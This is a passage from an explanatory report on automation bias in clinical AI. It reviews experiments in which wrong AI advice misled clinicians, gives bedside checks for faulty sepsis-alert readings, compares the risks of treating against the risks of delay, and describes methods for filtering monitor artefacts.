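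Festor and colleagues also found that physicians did not look at the monitor or the chart more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They took this as a sign that physicians were not investigating why the advice might be wrong. But the physicians had assessed the patient only minutes earlier. Someone who has just seen a high blood pressure doesn't need to look again to reject advice to give more vasopressor, and the high rate of stopping unsafe advice suggests that many remembered what they had seen. A doctor who gets a sepsis alert about a patient they have not yet examined has no memory of the patient's condition to compare it with.

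Several features of the experiment made the advice easier to reject than it might be on a ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the researchers acknowledge that this could make the stopping rate too high. The researchers allowed about seven minutes per patient and put the physicians under no time pressure. They also told the physicians that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively, which was a good reason to be suspicious.

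### Improving on poor advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used a real model, whose mistakes were less extreme. The model finds past patients similar to the current one and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations did better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but not in some types of complex case.

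The researchers gave complex cases to 228 critical care physicians in the United States. For each patient, the physician chose one of 14 to 16 plans that combined fluid or a diuretic, which removes fluid, with vasopressors. Five sepsis experts had scored every plan in advance without seeing the model's output, and the highest-scoring plans counted as optimal. Each physician made four to six decisions, one of them without advice. The advice came in one of three forms, assigned at random.

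| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself, and significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. They scored 56.3%, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians, but that difference could be due to chance.

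This was not because they recognised poor advice and ignored it. They chose exactly the recommended plan in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% without advice, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. But when the advice was poor, they often chose a plan one step away on either fluid or vasopressors, and these neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. Physicians tended to accept the recommended fluid and adjust the vasopressor. A few said the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and most of these had seen a single recommendation.

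Adjusting poor advice works only if a good treatment is close to the one recommended. The experiment had only six cases, so the benefit may depend on how far the model's advice happened to be from the best plan in each. A clinician who partly follows a false sepsis alert might give half a litre of fluid to a patient with heart failure who needs a diuretic. This is much safer than the 2.1 litres a sepsis protocol may call for, but still worse than giving none.

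When the model warned against good treatments, physicians chose those treatments in 4% of decisions, compared with 16% without advice. A false warning can therefore keep a patient from getting the right treatment.

### Experiments with larger effects

False warnings had a much larger effect when Lyell and colleagues tested 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students prescribed medicines for nine invented patients, and each patient's list included one dangerous prescription. When the alerts were wrong, the software gave no warning about the dangerous prescription and warned against a safe one.

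| Alerts | Missed the dangerous prescription | Left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

The students could open a standard drug reference directly from the alert. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always check, and that the reference was right if the two disagreed. Nearly two-thirds still followed the false alert. Leaving out a medicine may have felt cautious to them, whereas clinicians who see a sepsis alert may feel that treating the patient is the cautious choice.

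In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) set a task closer to the one that follows a sepsis alert. They gave 457 hospital clinicians the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with respiratory failure, and asked whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help and slightly more often with an ordinary AI model. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

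Some of the largest differences were in mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for reporting breast imaging. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
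|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Sánchez notes that this error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that the radiologists' errors did not affect any patients.

In one trial, errors in AI advice misled doctors who had been trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's reasoning scored 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment, and they were less likely to put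 the right diagnosis first. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, because every participant had taken the course.

Both the mammography experiment and the ChatGPT trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so the gap in results includes the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm of wrong advice. The students missed 78% of dangerous prescriptions with wrong alerts, 49% with no alerts and 8% with correct alerts. Wrong alerts therefore accounted for only 29 of the 70 percentage points between the wrong-alert and correct-alert results. A hospital that wants to know whether a false alert is worse than no alert needs the comparison with unaided clinicians.

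*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to treat the heart rhythm or prevent clots. Such errors are easier to count than needless treatment after a sepsis alert, because an expert can reread the stored tracing.

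### Missed cancers and silent software

Most of the mistakes described so far involved advice that clinicians could see, but an eye-tracking experiment led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham also tested what happens when software misses something. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, they also fixated on these cases slightly less often and more briefly.

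By contrast, on normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly judged normal rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. On one of these mammograms, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it, although the software displayed three false marks. The readers may have found these marks easy to dismiss and assumed the rest of the image was normal. The study is small and has an unusually high proportion of difficult cases, but it suggests that a missing alert can mislead people more than a false one. That would matter for a patient whose sepsis score is low because the monitor is missing heartbeats.

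### Why the results differ

Much of the difference is probably due to how obvious the error was. An intensive care physician knows that a patient with high blood pressure should not get much more vasopressor. A radiologist has less reason to object to a suggested category that is one step from the right one. Most false sepsis alerts are probably harder to recognise than the extreme doses in London, since heart failure and sepsis can both cause breathlessness and a fast heart rate.

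Experience helps, but how much depends on the task. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists got more than half the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, including some on which the software had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. In the London experiment, junior physicians stopped unsafe advice almost as often as senior ones, perhaps because the doses were extreme enough for anyone to notice.

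These experiments give little support to workload as an explanation, though it is plausible. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the wrong advice still misled them. The critical care physicians who improved on poor advice took a median of 106 seconds per decision. Lyell and colleagues interrupted the students with a dose calculation in some scenarios and gave them longer lists of medicines in others, and neither made automation bias worse. They suggest that the screen helped students resume their work. None of these experiments tested clinicians responsible for a dozen patients at night, and Lyell and colleagues suggest that more demanding competing tasks on a real ward might have a different effect.

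Clinicians also need evidence against the advice and the ability to use it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. Sánchez suggests that a mark on an image is easy to check because the reader can look at that spot, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had the X-ray and laboratory results in front of them, but having this evidence was not enough. The London physicians had examined the patient and chosen a dose before they saw the advice. This may have made them more resistant to it, but we can't tell from that experiment how much the order mattered because nobody saw the advice first.

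A clinician may also judge the patient correctly and still follow the software's wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which radiology residents saw some cases with a false estimate of cancer risk. When residents had categorized such a case correctly, they still changed the patient's management to match the false estimate 19.4% of the time. A sepsis study that measures only clinicians' diagnoses would miss this error.

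Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A hospital therefore can't assume that doctors will find a mistaken alert easier to reject if a nurse phones them about it.

### Explanations and reliability ratings

A common proposal is to show clinicians why the system reached its conclusion. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by giving half of their participants a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. The biased model lowered participants' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points with heatmaps and 11.3 without. The difference of about two points could be due to chance, but the margin of error also includes a benefit of up to seven points.

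The heatmaps contained useful evidence. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common at that age and irrelevant to pneumonia. Clinicians had to notice this and work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age.

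Explanations may not add much to correct advice either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. With explanations as well, it was 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Even a plain list of the readings that raised a sepsis score could mislead. If a loose electrode caused the alert by producing a false heart rate of 176, the list would correctly show that reading as a cause. A doctor who doesn't check the reading may then find the alert more convincing, because a heart rate that high is a good reason to worry.

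Warnings about the reliability of each recommendation have worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 72 doctors with training in AI on six cases, three of which came with ChatGPT recommendations that contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, produced by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

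Similar ratings could help with sepsis alerts if other models can detect errors in the first model's reasoning. They would help much less with a faulty sensor, because three models that all receive a heart rate of 176 and a breathing rate of 38 may agree that the patient is very ill. The doctor would then see a green light beside a false alert.

### When the monitor is wrong too

In the London simulation, the advice was wrong but the monitor was accurate, so a physician who doubted the recommended dose could find a good reason to reject it in the blood pressure reading. A faulty monitor removes that protection. If the loose electrode has raised the sepsis score, a doctor who checks the monitor after the alert sees the same heart rate of 176, which seems to confirm the alert.

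Nagendran and colleagues' gaze data suggest that this could be a serious weakness. Physicians looked at the monitor 12.5 times as much as chance would predict given its size in their view, and at the mannequin only 1.3 times as much. A mannequin doesn't sweat or turn pale, so physicians would probably look at a real patient more. But if they rely on the monitor even half as heavily on a ward, a false reading would corrupt the main source they use to check the advice.

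Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that staff receive 100 false sepsis alerts, 30 of them caused by faulty readings, and check each alert only against the monitor. The check exposes 10% of the false alerts caused by faulty readings and 83% of the rest, the rate at which the London physicians stopped unsafe advice.

| Cause of the false alert | Alerts | Rejected | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error with correct readings | 70 | 58 | 12 |
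| Faulty reading | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| Total | 100 | 61 | 39 |

Faulty readings cause less than a third of all false alerts in this example but more than two-thirds of the false alerts that staff follow. Experiments with correct readings could therefore overstate how well clinicians resist bad advice, because they leave out the errors clinicians are most likely to accept.

None of the experiments described here gave clinicians a false monitor reading and then measured whether they treated the patient. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes a related test in ten cases. Researchers shuffled the reasons given for an AI system's insulin doses and showed them to physicians without saying they were false. A physician can still compare those reasons with the patient's true blood glucose. The ECG study comes closer to a monitor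 fault because the error was in a computer's interpretation of the heart's signal, but the clinicians could still read the tracing themselves.

The London set-up would need only a few changes to test a faulty monitor. Researchers could detach an electrode from a mannequin with a pulse of 88 that participants can feel, make the monitor show 176 and send a sepsis alert. In other trials the pulse would really be 176. Comparing the two would show whether clinicians treat a false heart rate differently from a real one, and whether they feel the pulse before they order fluid. Eye-tracking alone would not be enough, because a doctor who looks at the monitor for a long time could be checking the trace or believing the number.

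## Checking the patient and the monitor before treating

Feeling the patient's pulse is the quickest way to check whether a heart rate of 176 is real. It takes under a minute and doesn't depend on the electrode that may have caused the alert. Most of the other checks are just as simple. Their order matters because a patient who looks seriously ill needs treatment while somebody else sorts out the monitor.

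| Step | Action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look at the patient, and call for help if they look seriously ill | Sepsis guidelines |
| 2 | Find the readings that raised the score | Partly guidelines |
| 3 | Inspect the waveform and the sensor | Mostly common practice |
| 4 | Repeat the suspect reading by another method | Mostly common practice |
| 5 | Look for infection, other diagnoses and reasons against standard treatment | Sepsis guidelines |
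| 6 | Decide, and set a time to look again | Sepsis guidelines |

A doctor who receives the alert on a phone can ask the nurse at the bedside to start on the first four steps.

### Looking at the patient

*Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2025), a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), tells clinicians to look for mottled or ashen skin, blue lips or tongue, and a rash that doesn't fade under pressure. If any of these is present, they should consider the risk higher than the NEWS2 score suggests. SCCM lists similar signs of unstable shock and adds an altered mental state. A loose electrode can't cause these signs, so they are good evidence even when every number on the screen is in doubt. Changes in skin colour are harder to see on dark skin, though, and some pulse oximeters overestimate these patients' oxygen levels.

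If the patient looks seriously ill, treatment should start at once. One person can take blood cultures and prepare antibiotics while another repeats the blood pressure. If the patient looks well, staff have time for the remaining steps, but the patient may still have sepsis.

### Checking the suspect reading

Some systems list the inputs that raised the score. When a system doesn't, staff can compare the latest vital signs with earlier ones. Clinicians interviewed for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022) wanted alerts to include trends in vital signs. One nurse complained of alerts for every small change in heart rate, giving the example of a patient whose heart rate reaches 120 when they get out of bed for the first time in two weeks. Because that reading would be correct, staff could explain it by asking what the patient had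 been doing but not by checking the sensor.

A jump in heart rate from 88 to 176 within a minute suggests an artefact, but it could be a real rhythm disturbance. NICE warns that older people may develop a new rhythm disturbance in response to infection, so staff should check the patient's pulse before dismissing the jump.

The guidelines partly support questioning a single extreme value. NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis* recommends that clinicians judge the likely cause when one vital sign adds three points to a NEWS2 score. It gives a pre-existing condition as an example of a cause other than infection. A loose electrode could also be the cause, but then staff need to take a new reading as well as explain the old one.

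Staff can check that each counted heartbeat has a clear spike on the ECG, and that the ECG heart rate matches the oximeter's pulse rate. They should also check the electrodes, the finger clip, the blood pressure cuff and the height of any arterial-line transducer. They then repeat the suspect measurement using a method that avoids the original fault.

| Suspect reading | Independent check | Caution |
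|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Feel the pulse, or listen to the heart with a stethoscope | The wrist pulse can miss weak beats if the rhythm is irregular |
| Breathing rate | Watch the chest and count for a full minute | Talking changes the rate |
| Blood pressure | Use a manual cuff of the right size, with the arm at heart level | Restarting the automatic cuff repeats any error in size or position |
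| Oxygen saturation | Move the clip to a warm finger or an ear | A weak signal may be a sign of shock |
| Temperature | Use a second thermometer at another site | A normal temperature does not rule out sepsis |

An arterial blood sample can resolve any remaining doubt about the oxygen level. SCCM advises an arterial line for a patient in shock whose cuff readings remain inconsistent.

Staff should enter the corrected values in the record, because software that carries old values forward may otherwise go on using the false ones.

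### Looking for infection and reasons for caution

A correct but abnormal reading does not show that the cause is an infection. NICE calls for a thorough examination to find a source, such as an infected wound. Clinicians should also ask about recent fever or shivering, and how often the patient has passed urine in the past 18 hours. Families may notice a change in behaviour that a doctor meeting the patient for the first time would miss.

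The same examination can reveal reasons to change the standard treatment. Heart failure or a dialysis catheter, like the one Adam Hart noticed in Henderson, calls for caution with fluid. An allergy may rule out the usual antibiotic, and a patient who has already received antibiotics for this illness may not need another first dose.

Blood tests provide evidence independent of the monitor. NICE treats a lactate level above 2 millimoles per litre, or signs of acute kidney injury, as evidence that organs are short of blood flow. Either finding means treating a moderate-risk patient with suspected infection as high risk, although neither confirms sepsis on its own.

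Guidelines differ on procalcitonin, a substance in the blood that tends to rise in bacterial infection. NICE's draft update, *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2026), advises clinicians to consider measuring it in patients at high or moderate risk, but SCCM suggests not using it to decide whether to start antibiotics. The NICE draft keeps the existing time limits for antibiotics, so waiting for a procalcitonin result would not justify giving them late.

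### What needless treatment costs

Repeating the readings is almost no burden to the patient, but it takes staff time. If a hospital flags 28 patients a day and each check takes ten minutes, staff spend nearly five hours a day on them. Blood tests require a needle stick and some laboratory work. Cultures need more blood, and skin bacteria can contaminate the sample, which may lead to antibiotics for an infection the patient doesn't have.

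Patients are commonly given antibiotics they don't need. Prescott and colleagues estimate that about 10–30% of patients initially treated for sepsis turn out not to have a bacterial infection. *Prevalence and predictors of confirmed infection in patients receiving empiric antimicrobials* cites a figure suggesting that about half of all antimicrobial prescriptions in intensive care may be unnecessary, though this is not limited to patients with suspected sepsis.

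Unneeded antibiotics usually do little harm to each patient. *Antibiotic Treatment in Patients Hospitalized for Nonsevere COVID-19* covers 520,405 patients with a viral illness that antibiotics do not treat. Those given antibiotics for possible bacterial pneumonia had slightly higher odds of getting worse or dying. The absolute differences were too small to matter clinically, and may have arisen because doctors chose antibiotics for patients who already looked sicker.

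A needless course of antibiotics also does less harm if someone stops it. Mulligan, Ismail and colleagues (2024), in *Adherence to stewardship recommendations for antibiotic discontinuation reduces antibiotic-associated adverse drug events*, studied inpatients at four hospitals who were unlikely to have a bacterial infection. An infectious disease physician left a note in each record recommending that the treating team stop the antibiotics. Patients whose teams did so within 48 hours had fewer adverse drug events. A doctor who starts antibiotics at 2 a.m. after an uncertain alert should therefore make sure the day team reviews the prescription.

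The effect on a whole hospital is less clear. *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis*, a review of protocols that speed up treatment, found only three studies that reported on such harm. In one, resistant infections did not increase. In another, emergency patients became slightly more likely to receive antibiotics, but adverse events from the drugs did not increase. In the third, the rate of multidrug-resistant organisms rose from 0.35% to 0.72%.

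A doctor can cancel the next dose of an antibiotic, but removing two litres of fluid from a patient with failing kidneys may take dialysis. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes an African trial in which aggressive fluid treatment was associated with worse breathing and more deaths. Such harm generally appears at larger volumes. In one trial that Prescott and colleagues cite, patients on the fluid protocol received a median of 3.5 litres in six hours, compared with 2.0 litres under usual care.

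Trials in richer countries found similar death rates with restrictive and generous fluid treatment. But Nguyen and colleagues note that patients had already received about 30 millilitres per kilogram before they joined, so these trials did not test the first two litres. The trials also enrolled people with sepsis, so they can't show how the same volume affects someone with a false alert.

Guidelines differ on how much fluid to give. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine suggests up to 30 millilitres per kilogram, while the Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests at least that much. NICE starts with 250 millilitres over 10 to 15 minutes and requires a reassessment after each dose, with senior advice if the patient has not improved enough after one litre. NICE's approach is safer after a doubtful alert because staff must reassess the patient after the first 250 millilitres, about an eighth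 of the 2.1-litre minimum that the Campaign suggests for a 70-kilogram person.

### What delay costs

*Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis* followed 29,647 adults and found that those who received timely antibiotics were significantly less likely to die within 30 days. The difference remained after adjustment for symptoms, which matters because patients with obvious symptoms may get both faster treatment and a clearer diagnosis.

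A short delay in treatment seems to matter less for patients who are not in shock than for those who are. *Antibiotic De-Escalation in the Intensive Care Unit* cites a study of nearly 50,000 patient encounters in New York State. Among patients who didn't need drugs to support their blood pressure, the odds of death did not rise significantly with each hour of delay, though a small effect could still exist.

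The time limits reflect this difference:

| Surviving Sepsis Campaign | Antibiotics | NICE, if infection is suspected | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic shock, even if only possible, or probable sepsis | Ideally within 1 hour | High risk | Within 1 hour |
| Possible sepsis without shock | Within 3 hours if concern persists | Moderate risk | May wait up to 3 hours |
| Infection unlikely, no shock | Withhold and watch closely | Low risk | May wait up to 6 hours |

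Kathryn Pendleton, who directs an intensive care unit, told CHEST Physician that the 2026 Campaign guideline had "backed off a bit" from requiring antibiotics in the first hour, but Prescott and colleagues say their advice on timing has not changed since 2021.

A bedside check fits easily within these limits. Feeling the pulse, counting breaths and taking a manual blood pressure should take about five minutes. Even if each hour of delay really reduced survival by eight percentage points, five minutes would lower a septic patient's chance of survival by about 0.7 points. If 12% of flagged patients have sepsis, the average reduction across all flagged patients is less than 0.1 points.

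Waiting an hour for a technician or a new sensor is different, because it could use up the whole time limit for a patient in shock. Taking blood cultures can also cause delay. They are best taken before antibiotics. In a study of 325 patients that Prescott and colleagues cite, 31% had positive cultures before treatment and only 19% about 70 minutes after it. But if taking blood is difficult, a patient with low blood pressure should still get the antibiotics on time.

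Some doctors may skip the check because they worry about the hospital's results on SEP-1, a US measure that a case fails if staff miss any required step. However, Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers at three hospitals agreed on the SEP-1 start time in only 36% of cases. With the start time that uncertain, skipping a five-minute check is unlikely to make much difference to the result.

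### How likely sepsis must be before treatment

The probability that justifies treatment depends on what the treatment can do. Let p be the probability of sepsis after the checks, B the net benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. On average, treatment does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

The values below are invented and measured in arbitrary points. For antibiotics, "benefit" means the benefit of starting now rather than waiting for test results.

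| Action | Patient | Benefit (B) | Harm (H) | Treat above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood tests | Any flagged patient | 10 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Antibiotics now | In shock | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Antibiotics now | Not in shock | 15 | 5 | 25% |
| 2.1 litres of fluid | Low blood pressure, healthy heart | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 2.1 litres of fluid | Low blood pressure, heart failure | 20 | 60 | 75% |
| 250 millilitres of fluid | Low blood pressure, heart failure | 10 | 5 | 33% |

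Suppose a patient who is not in shock has a 12% chance of sepsis after an alert, as at Michigan with the original Epic model. That chance is high enough to justify blood tests but not immediate antibiotics. Giving antibiotics to 100 such patients would produce 12 × 15 = 180 points of benefit and 88 × 5 = 440 points of harm. A fluid bolus is not justified either, even for a patient with low blood pressure and a healthy heart, if the chance of sepsis is still 12% after accounting for the low pressure.

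At a 50% chance of sepsis, antibiotics are worthwhile, and so is the full volume of fluid for a patient with low blood pressure and a healthy heart. For a patient with heart failure, the table supports only the small dose of fluid.

The large volume has a high threshold in heart failure because it may harm patients with sepsis as well as those without it, which lowers B and raises H. These values may be too pessimistic. Prescott and colleagues cite a retrospective study in which patients, including those with heart failure or end-stage kidney disease, were more likely to die if they did not receive 30 millilitres per kilogram within three hours. If the benefit for heart failure patients were 40 and the harm 20, the threshold would fall to 33%, and a 50% chance of sepsis would justify the full volume. Because the values are so uncertain, giving small doses and reassessing after each is a sensible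 compromise.

The formula also shows why a patient who looks ill should not wait for a monitor check. Grey skin and confusion make sepsis more likely, and if the patient is in shock, prompt antibiotics can help more, so the threshold for treatment is lower (5% in the table). Finding a loose electrode is unlikely to bring such a patient's risk of sepsis below that.

No doctor will do this calculation at the bedside, and nobody knows the true values. A hospital can still use it when writing a protocol, to check that an alert alone doesn't trigger both a blood test and two litres of fluid. The hospital should include harm from antibiotic resistance in H, since much of it falls on future patients and is easy to overlook when treating one person.

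### When the sensor is loose and the patient is ill

Finding a fault can lead staff to rule out sepsis too soon. A nurse might replace a loose electrode, see the alert clear and leave. But the fault explains only the false reading, and the patient may still have sepsis.

Suppose another patient has a true heart rate of 104, a breathing rate of 26 and a systolic pressure of 98. Electrical noise makes the monitor show a heart rate of 176, and the invented model from the loose-electrode example estimates a 72% risk of sepsis. With the correct heart rate, the model estimates 23%. The alert clears because this is below the 50% threshold, but the estimated risk is still more than seven times the 3% for the patient with the loose electrode.

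NEWS2 gives a clearer warning. If the other vital signs are normal, correcting the heart rate lowers the score only from 8 to 6. The breathing rate alone contributes three points. If a clinician thinks infection is the likely cause of the fast breathing, NICE advises treating the patient as high risk, with antibiotics within an hour. A nurse who checked only the heart rate would miss the fast breathing, so finding one false reading should prompt a check of all the vital signs.

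NICE notes that oxygen saturation may be difficult to measure because shock has caused poor circulation. A nurse who tries the clip on different fingers to get a better signal should also check how alert the patient is and whether their hands are cold.

Normal readings can be misleading too. Older or very frail people may not develop a fever, medicines such as beta-blockers can keep the heart rate from rising, and young people can have sepsis with normal blood pressure. In NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the guideline committee agreed that NEWS2 should support clinical judgement, not replace it. A nurse who is still worried after fixing the sensor should therefore call a doctor even if the new score is low.

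If infection is still possible, NICE calls for a new NEWS2 score every 30 minutes for patients at high risk, every hour for those at moderate risk and every four to six hours for those at low risk. The nurse should record the fault, the corrected readings and the time of the next check, so that the next shift doesn't see only a cleared alert.

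## Filtering faulty readings and letting the model withhold a score

A bedside check finds a loose electrode only after the alert has interrupted someone. Software can look for faults before the reading reaches the sepsis model. If it finds one, it can drop the reading, wait for more data, or withhold the score and show staff the reason. Each of these responses can also cause staff to miss a patient who is really ill.

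### Range, rate of change and signal quality

A range check rejects physically implausible values. It would reject the 162 breaths a minute that a monitor in San Francisco displayed while a patient was probably brushing their teeth, but it would accept a heart rate of 176 because some patients really have one. Narrowing the range to exclude 176 would also remove the readings of patients with a dangerous heart rhythm.

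A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the ones before it. Because a sudden jump may be real, the software should hold the value for further checks rather than delete it. The check also misses persistent faults. An arterial-line transducer left at the wrong height, for example, shifts the pressure reading once and then keeps it steady at the wrong level.

Other checks use the waveform, the continuous trace from which the monitor calculates its numbers. A signal quality index rates how physiologically reasonable that trace is. Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues (2019), in *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, built several such indices, which measured how closely successive heartbeats resembled one another, how much the spikes varied in height and how sharp they were. One patient's heartbeats usually look alike, while electrical noise is irregular. The researchers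 also treated a signal that held exactly the same value for two seconds as a sign of a disconnected probe, and used a separate method to find T waves that the software had counted as heartbeats.

A sepsis system that receives only a heart rate once a minute can't do any of this, so the monitor has to calculate the index and send it with the heart rate. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* summarises an earlier review of artefact detection, which found that most methods lacked proper validation and that hospitals rarely used them. Manufacturers also process signals with filters they don't disclose, so a method that works on one company's monitors may fail on another's. A hospital should ask for test results from its own type of monitor.

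### Comparing sensors

If the ECG shows a heart rate of 176 and the pulse oximeter shows 88, the ECG is probably counting something other than heartbeats. The comparison is useful because the two sensors usually fail for different reasons. The same check doesn't work between heart rate and breathing rate when both come from the same electrodes.

Au-Yeung and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that checked heart rhythm alarms against the arterial pressure signal. It silenced 59.7% of false alarms, but also 9.4% of true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. It silenced no other true alarms. Most ward patients have no arterial line, so the second signal has to come from the oximeter. The oximeter's signal weakens when circulation is poor, so it may disagree with the heart rhythm monitor most often in patients going into shock.

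Their own system combined signal quality with features of the ECG, pulse and pressure signals. They used 1,250 alarms from a 2015 public competition, which experts had labelled true or false, and tested the system on 500 of them. It kept 95% of the true alarms and silenced 85% of the false ones. For ventricular tachycardia, a rhythm that can kill, it kept only 88% of the true alarms.

For abnormally slow heart rates, the first version kept only 74% of true alarms. The researchers then changed the software to count the rate from the most reliable signal. The new version kept 97% of true alarms but silenced fewer false ones (62%, down from 74%). They made this change after seeing the test results, so the improvement may be smaller on new patients. In *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model*, Khanolkar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to classify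 ventricular tachycardia alarms from raw waveforms, without hand-designed quality measures.

### Waiting to see whether a change lasts

Many artefacts are brief, so software can also ignore an abnormal reading until it has lasted for a set time. *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home* tested such rules on recordings from 98 patients recently discharged from a Copenhagen hospital. The required time was shorter for more extreme readings.

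| Reading | Time before an alert |
|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation 92% or below | 60 minutes |
| Oxygen saturation 80% or below | 1 minute |
| Breathing rate 24 or above | 5 minutes |
| Heart rate 111 or above | 60 minutes |
| Heart rate above 130 | 30 minutes |
| Systolic pressure below 90 mmHg | 30 minutes |
| Systolic pressure below 70 mmHg | One measurement |

The median number of alerts per patient per day was 74 without filtering, 67 after artefacts were removed, and 5 after waiting times were also added. The researchers reported average reductions of 18% and 84%, respectively. The 18% is only a rough guide to how many alerts were artefacts, because the rules for repeating an alert also changed between the two versions. Alerts for saturation of 88% or below became more frequent after artefact removal. Still, most of the alerts that disappeared had probably come from real but brief changes,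 such as a fast heart rate while climbing stairs.

Three patients had a serious medical event during monitoring or within a day after it ended. In the 24 hours before the event, they had 17, 22 and 34 alerts without filtering, and 0, 3 and 8 with it. A hospital that judged filtering only by the number of alerts removed would count the first patient as a success. Three patients are too few to estimate how often filtering hides a deterioration, and the first patient's 17 alerts may have been unrelated to the event.

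These waiting times would be risky in a sepsis system. A patient with a heart rate of 125 would wait an hour for an alert, which is as long as the guidelines allow for giving antibiotics in septic shock. False readings from an electrode that had been loose for ten minutes would still pass the five-minute rule for breathing rate. It makes more sense to delay only the readings that have failed another check, and only for minutes.

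### Learned artefact filters

A classifier can be trained to combine such clues using alarms that experts have labelled. The Pittsburgh group whose counts of real and false alerts appear earlier trained a larger filter on heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation from 294 admissions, using one reading every 20 seconds, and tested it on another 2,057. The filter cut the total duration of artefact alarms by 94%, which reduced the duration of all alarms by 31%, according to their conference abstract in *36th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (Bateman, Sharpe and colleagues, 2016).

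The two percentages are consistent if about a third of alarm time came from artefact. In 100 hours of alarms, about 33 would be artefact, and the filter would remove 31 of them. These hours are approximate because the amount of artefact in the full data was estimated from a labelled sample.

The filter also removed some real alerts, which the 94% doesn't measure. The abstract's accuracy graph marks a setting at which the filter wrongly removes 30% of them. If that share held for alerts of every length, the filter would silence about 20 of the 67 hours of real alarms. The abstract doesn't make clear whether the 94% applies at this setting, so a hospital considering such a filter should ask for both numbers at the same setting.

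### When the training labels are wrong

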